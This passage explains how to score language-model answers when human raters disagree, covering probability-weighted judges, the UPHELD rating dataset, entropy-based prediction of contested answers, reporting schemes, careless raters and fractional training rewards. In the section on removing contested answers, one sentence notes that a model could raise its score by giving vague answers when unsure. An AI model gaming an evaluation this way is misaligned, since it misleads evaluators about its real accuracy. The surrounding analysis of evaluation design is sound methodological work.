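A single model can provide more than one label because it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average verdict, weighted by these probabilities, consistently predicted human preferences better than the most likely verdict did. If a judge gives "same" a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 answers, using its most likely verdict accepts all 100, while averaging gives a total score of 60. This improvement takes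 little extra computation, but a probability of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that 60% of people would accept the answer.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide human ratings for testing such judges. Their data set, UPHELD, contains conversations written by professional script writers. Five people compared each model reply with the writer's own next line and scored how closely the content matched on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the style and judged whether the reply was reasonable. The team collected about 153,600 sets of scores on 30,700 replies.

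In one conversation, a user asks how to check which printer is the default. The script writer's reply and the model's reply both name the menus on Windows and Mac, but the model's also explains how to change the default and offers more help. One rater gave the content 3 out of 5, for "some overlap", although someone who only wanted to find the menu could use either reply.

Subasic and colleagues found that individual model judges did not reliably predict the human scores. Combining several kinds of judge improved the correlation by about 30%. To check that the raters were paying attention, the team included rephrased versions of the writers' own lines and random replies. The raters passed this check, giving the rephrased lines the highest scores and the random replies the lowest. Keeping all five scores also lets a researcher test judges separately on replies that divided people. On those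 replies, a judge could correlate well with the average score but fail to reproduce the spread.

### Predicting which answers will divide people

Evaluators could save more if a program identified the contested answers before anyone rated them. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to do this on 2,750 short answers by school students, each graded by two people. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six explanations of the grade it deserved, and the researchers grouped the explanations by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy. They expected the human graders to disagree more on answers where GPT-4's explanations varied.

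Entropy had a real but weak relationship with how far apart the graders were. The correlation was 0.17, so entropy accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the graders' disagreement. A strongly disputed answer had higher entropy than another answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was slightly above 0.2 in biology and English but almost zero in science and English language arts.

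Some of the weakness comes from having only two graders, who will often agree by chance on an answer that would divide a larger group. Even a perfect predictor of contested answers would therefore correlate only modestly with their disagreement. Other failures come from the method. On one science answer, the human graders disagreed, but GPT-4's explanations were all the same, so the entropy was zero. In another case, the graders agreed on the score, but the entropy was high. The explanations included "No comparison to pythons" and "Mentions diets but no contrast", which could be two ways of making the same complaint. The method for predicting disagreement thus depends on the same kind of equivalence judgment that people dispute.

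A newer model might do better than GPT-4. At GPT-4's level of accuracy, an evaluator who sent only the high-entropy answers to human raters would miss many contested ones, so a small first round of human verdicts is a safer way to find them.

### Five ways to report contested answers

In the earlier benchmark example, model A had 700 clear matches and 60 contested ones, and model B had 720 and 20. If people divide over every contested answer as in the earlier table, with 30% accepting only "same", 30% accepting only "different" and 40% accepting both, four of the five ways of reporting give the following scores. Average acceptance is calculated in two ways.

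| Report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule that rejects contested answers | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Strict and lenient scores side by side | 70.0% to 76.0% | 72.0% to 74.0% |
| Average acceptance, from forced choices | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Average acceptance, from response sets | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| Contested answers removed | 74.5% | 73.5% |

A written rule takes little effort to apply and is repeatable. But the score doesn't show how many answers depended on the rule, so a reader with a different purpose can't tell whether the ranking would change under a different rule.

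Strict and lenient scores show this with little extra work, because a program can grade the same answers under two sets of instructions. But they don't show how many people favour each standard. Model A's range would be the same whether 1% or 99% of readers accepted its contested answers.

Average acceptance uses that information but hides how raters divide. A score of 73% could come from raters who all find the contested answers half convincing, or from two groups that would give 70% and 76%. The score also depends heavily on how the evaluator collects and counts verdicts. With the same raters holding the same views, model B leads when they have to choose, model A leads when the evaluator counts everyone who finds "same" reasonable, and the models tie at 73% when accepting both verdicts counts as half a vote.

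Removing contested answers puts A ahead here, even though B has more clear matches. The scores in the table leave out 60 of A's answers and only 20 of B's. Removing the same questions for both models would be fairer, but then one model's vague answer could exclude a question that the other answered correctly. A model could also raise its score by giving vague answers when unsure, if graders tended to treat those answers as contested.

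The fifth option is to publish the full distribution of verdicts for each answer. Readers can then apply their own cutoff, such as accepting an answer if 70% of raters do. With response sets and anonymous rater labels, they can also see whether the same people are always lenient. This option loses the least information, but it costs the most and gives no ranking until someone chooses how to combine the verdicts.

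### Whether distributions preserve carelessness

A full distribution includes votes from people who weren't paying attention. How much harm this does depends on whether their mistakes favour one verdict. Suppose 10% of raters click at random and a share *p* of the careful raters say "same". The recorded share is:

0.9p + 0.05

Suppose 10% of raters are careless and click at random. If every careful rater says "same", 95% of the recorded ratings are "same", and if the careful raters divide evenly, 50% are. Random clicking makes clear pairs look slightly contested but can't make them look evenly split. If the careless raters always click "same" instead, an even split becomes 55%, and every answer looks more acceptable than it is.

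Simulations by Guerdan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Even error rates of 40% or more had little effect on estimates of how common a property was, as long as the errors didn't favour one verdict. Errors also rarely changed the ranking of judges when the researchers compared response sets, because the same faulty human ratings applied to every judge. However, the researchers created the simulated judges by adding random variation unrelated to the raters' errors. A real judge trained on careless verdicts might repeat their mistakes and get credit for them.

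Storing only the majority label discards the individual votes that could identify careless raters. An evaluator who keeps the votes can use hidden easy items to estimate how often raters make mistakes and in which direction. Asking raters to recheck their reasons later, as in VariErr, can catch some of the remaining errors.

### Whether leaderboards and training need one number

A leaderboard can rank models without a single label for each answer. The evaluator can keep the distribution of labels for each answer and combine these distributions at the end under a published rule. The headline score can still be one number, with the strict and lenient scores beside it to show whether contested answers could change the ranking.

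Training is a harder case. A developer could reward each answer by the share of raters who accept it, since GRPO works with fractional rewards. In the example, "1998" would then get a reward of 0.4 if the raters had made forced choices and 0.7 if they had given response sets. As with any partial credit for a bare year, the model would get a higher expected reward from guessing the full date only if it was sure enough of that date, which means more than 40% sure in the first case and more than 70% in the second.

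The raters judged only whether a year could count as the same as a full date. Nobody asked them how harmful a wrong date would be, so neither percentage is a sensible threshold for how sure a model should be before it gives an exact date. A developer can use the raters' verdicts to find which answers need a rule, but not to decide how large the reward should be.
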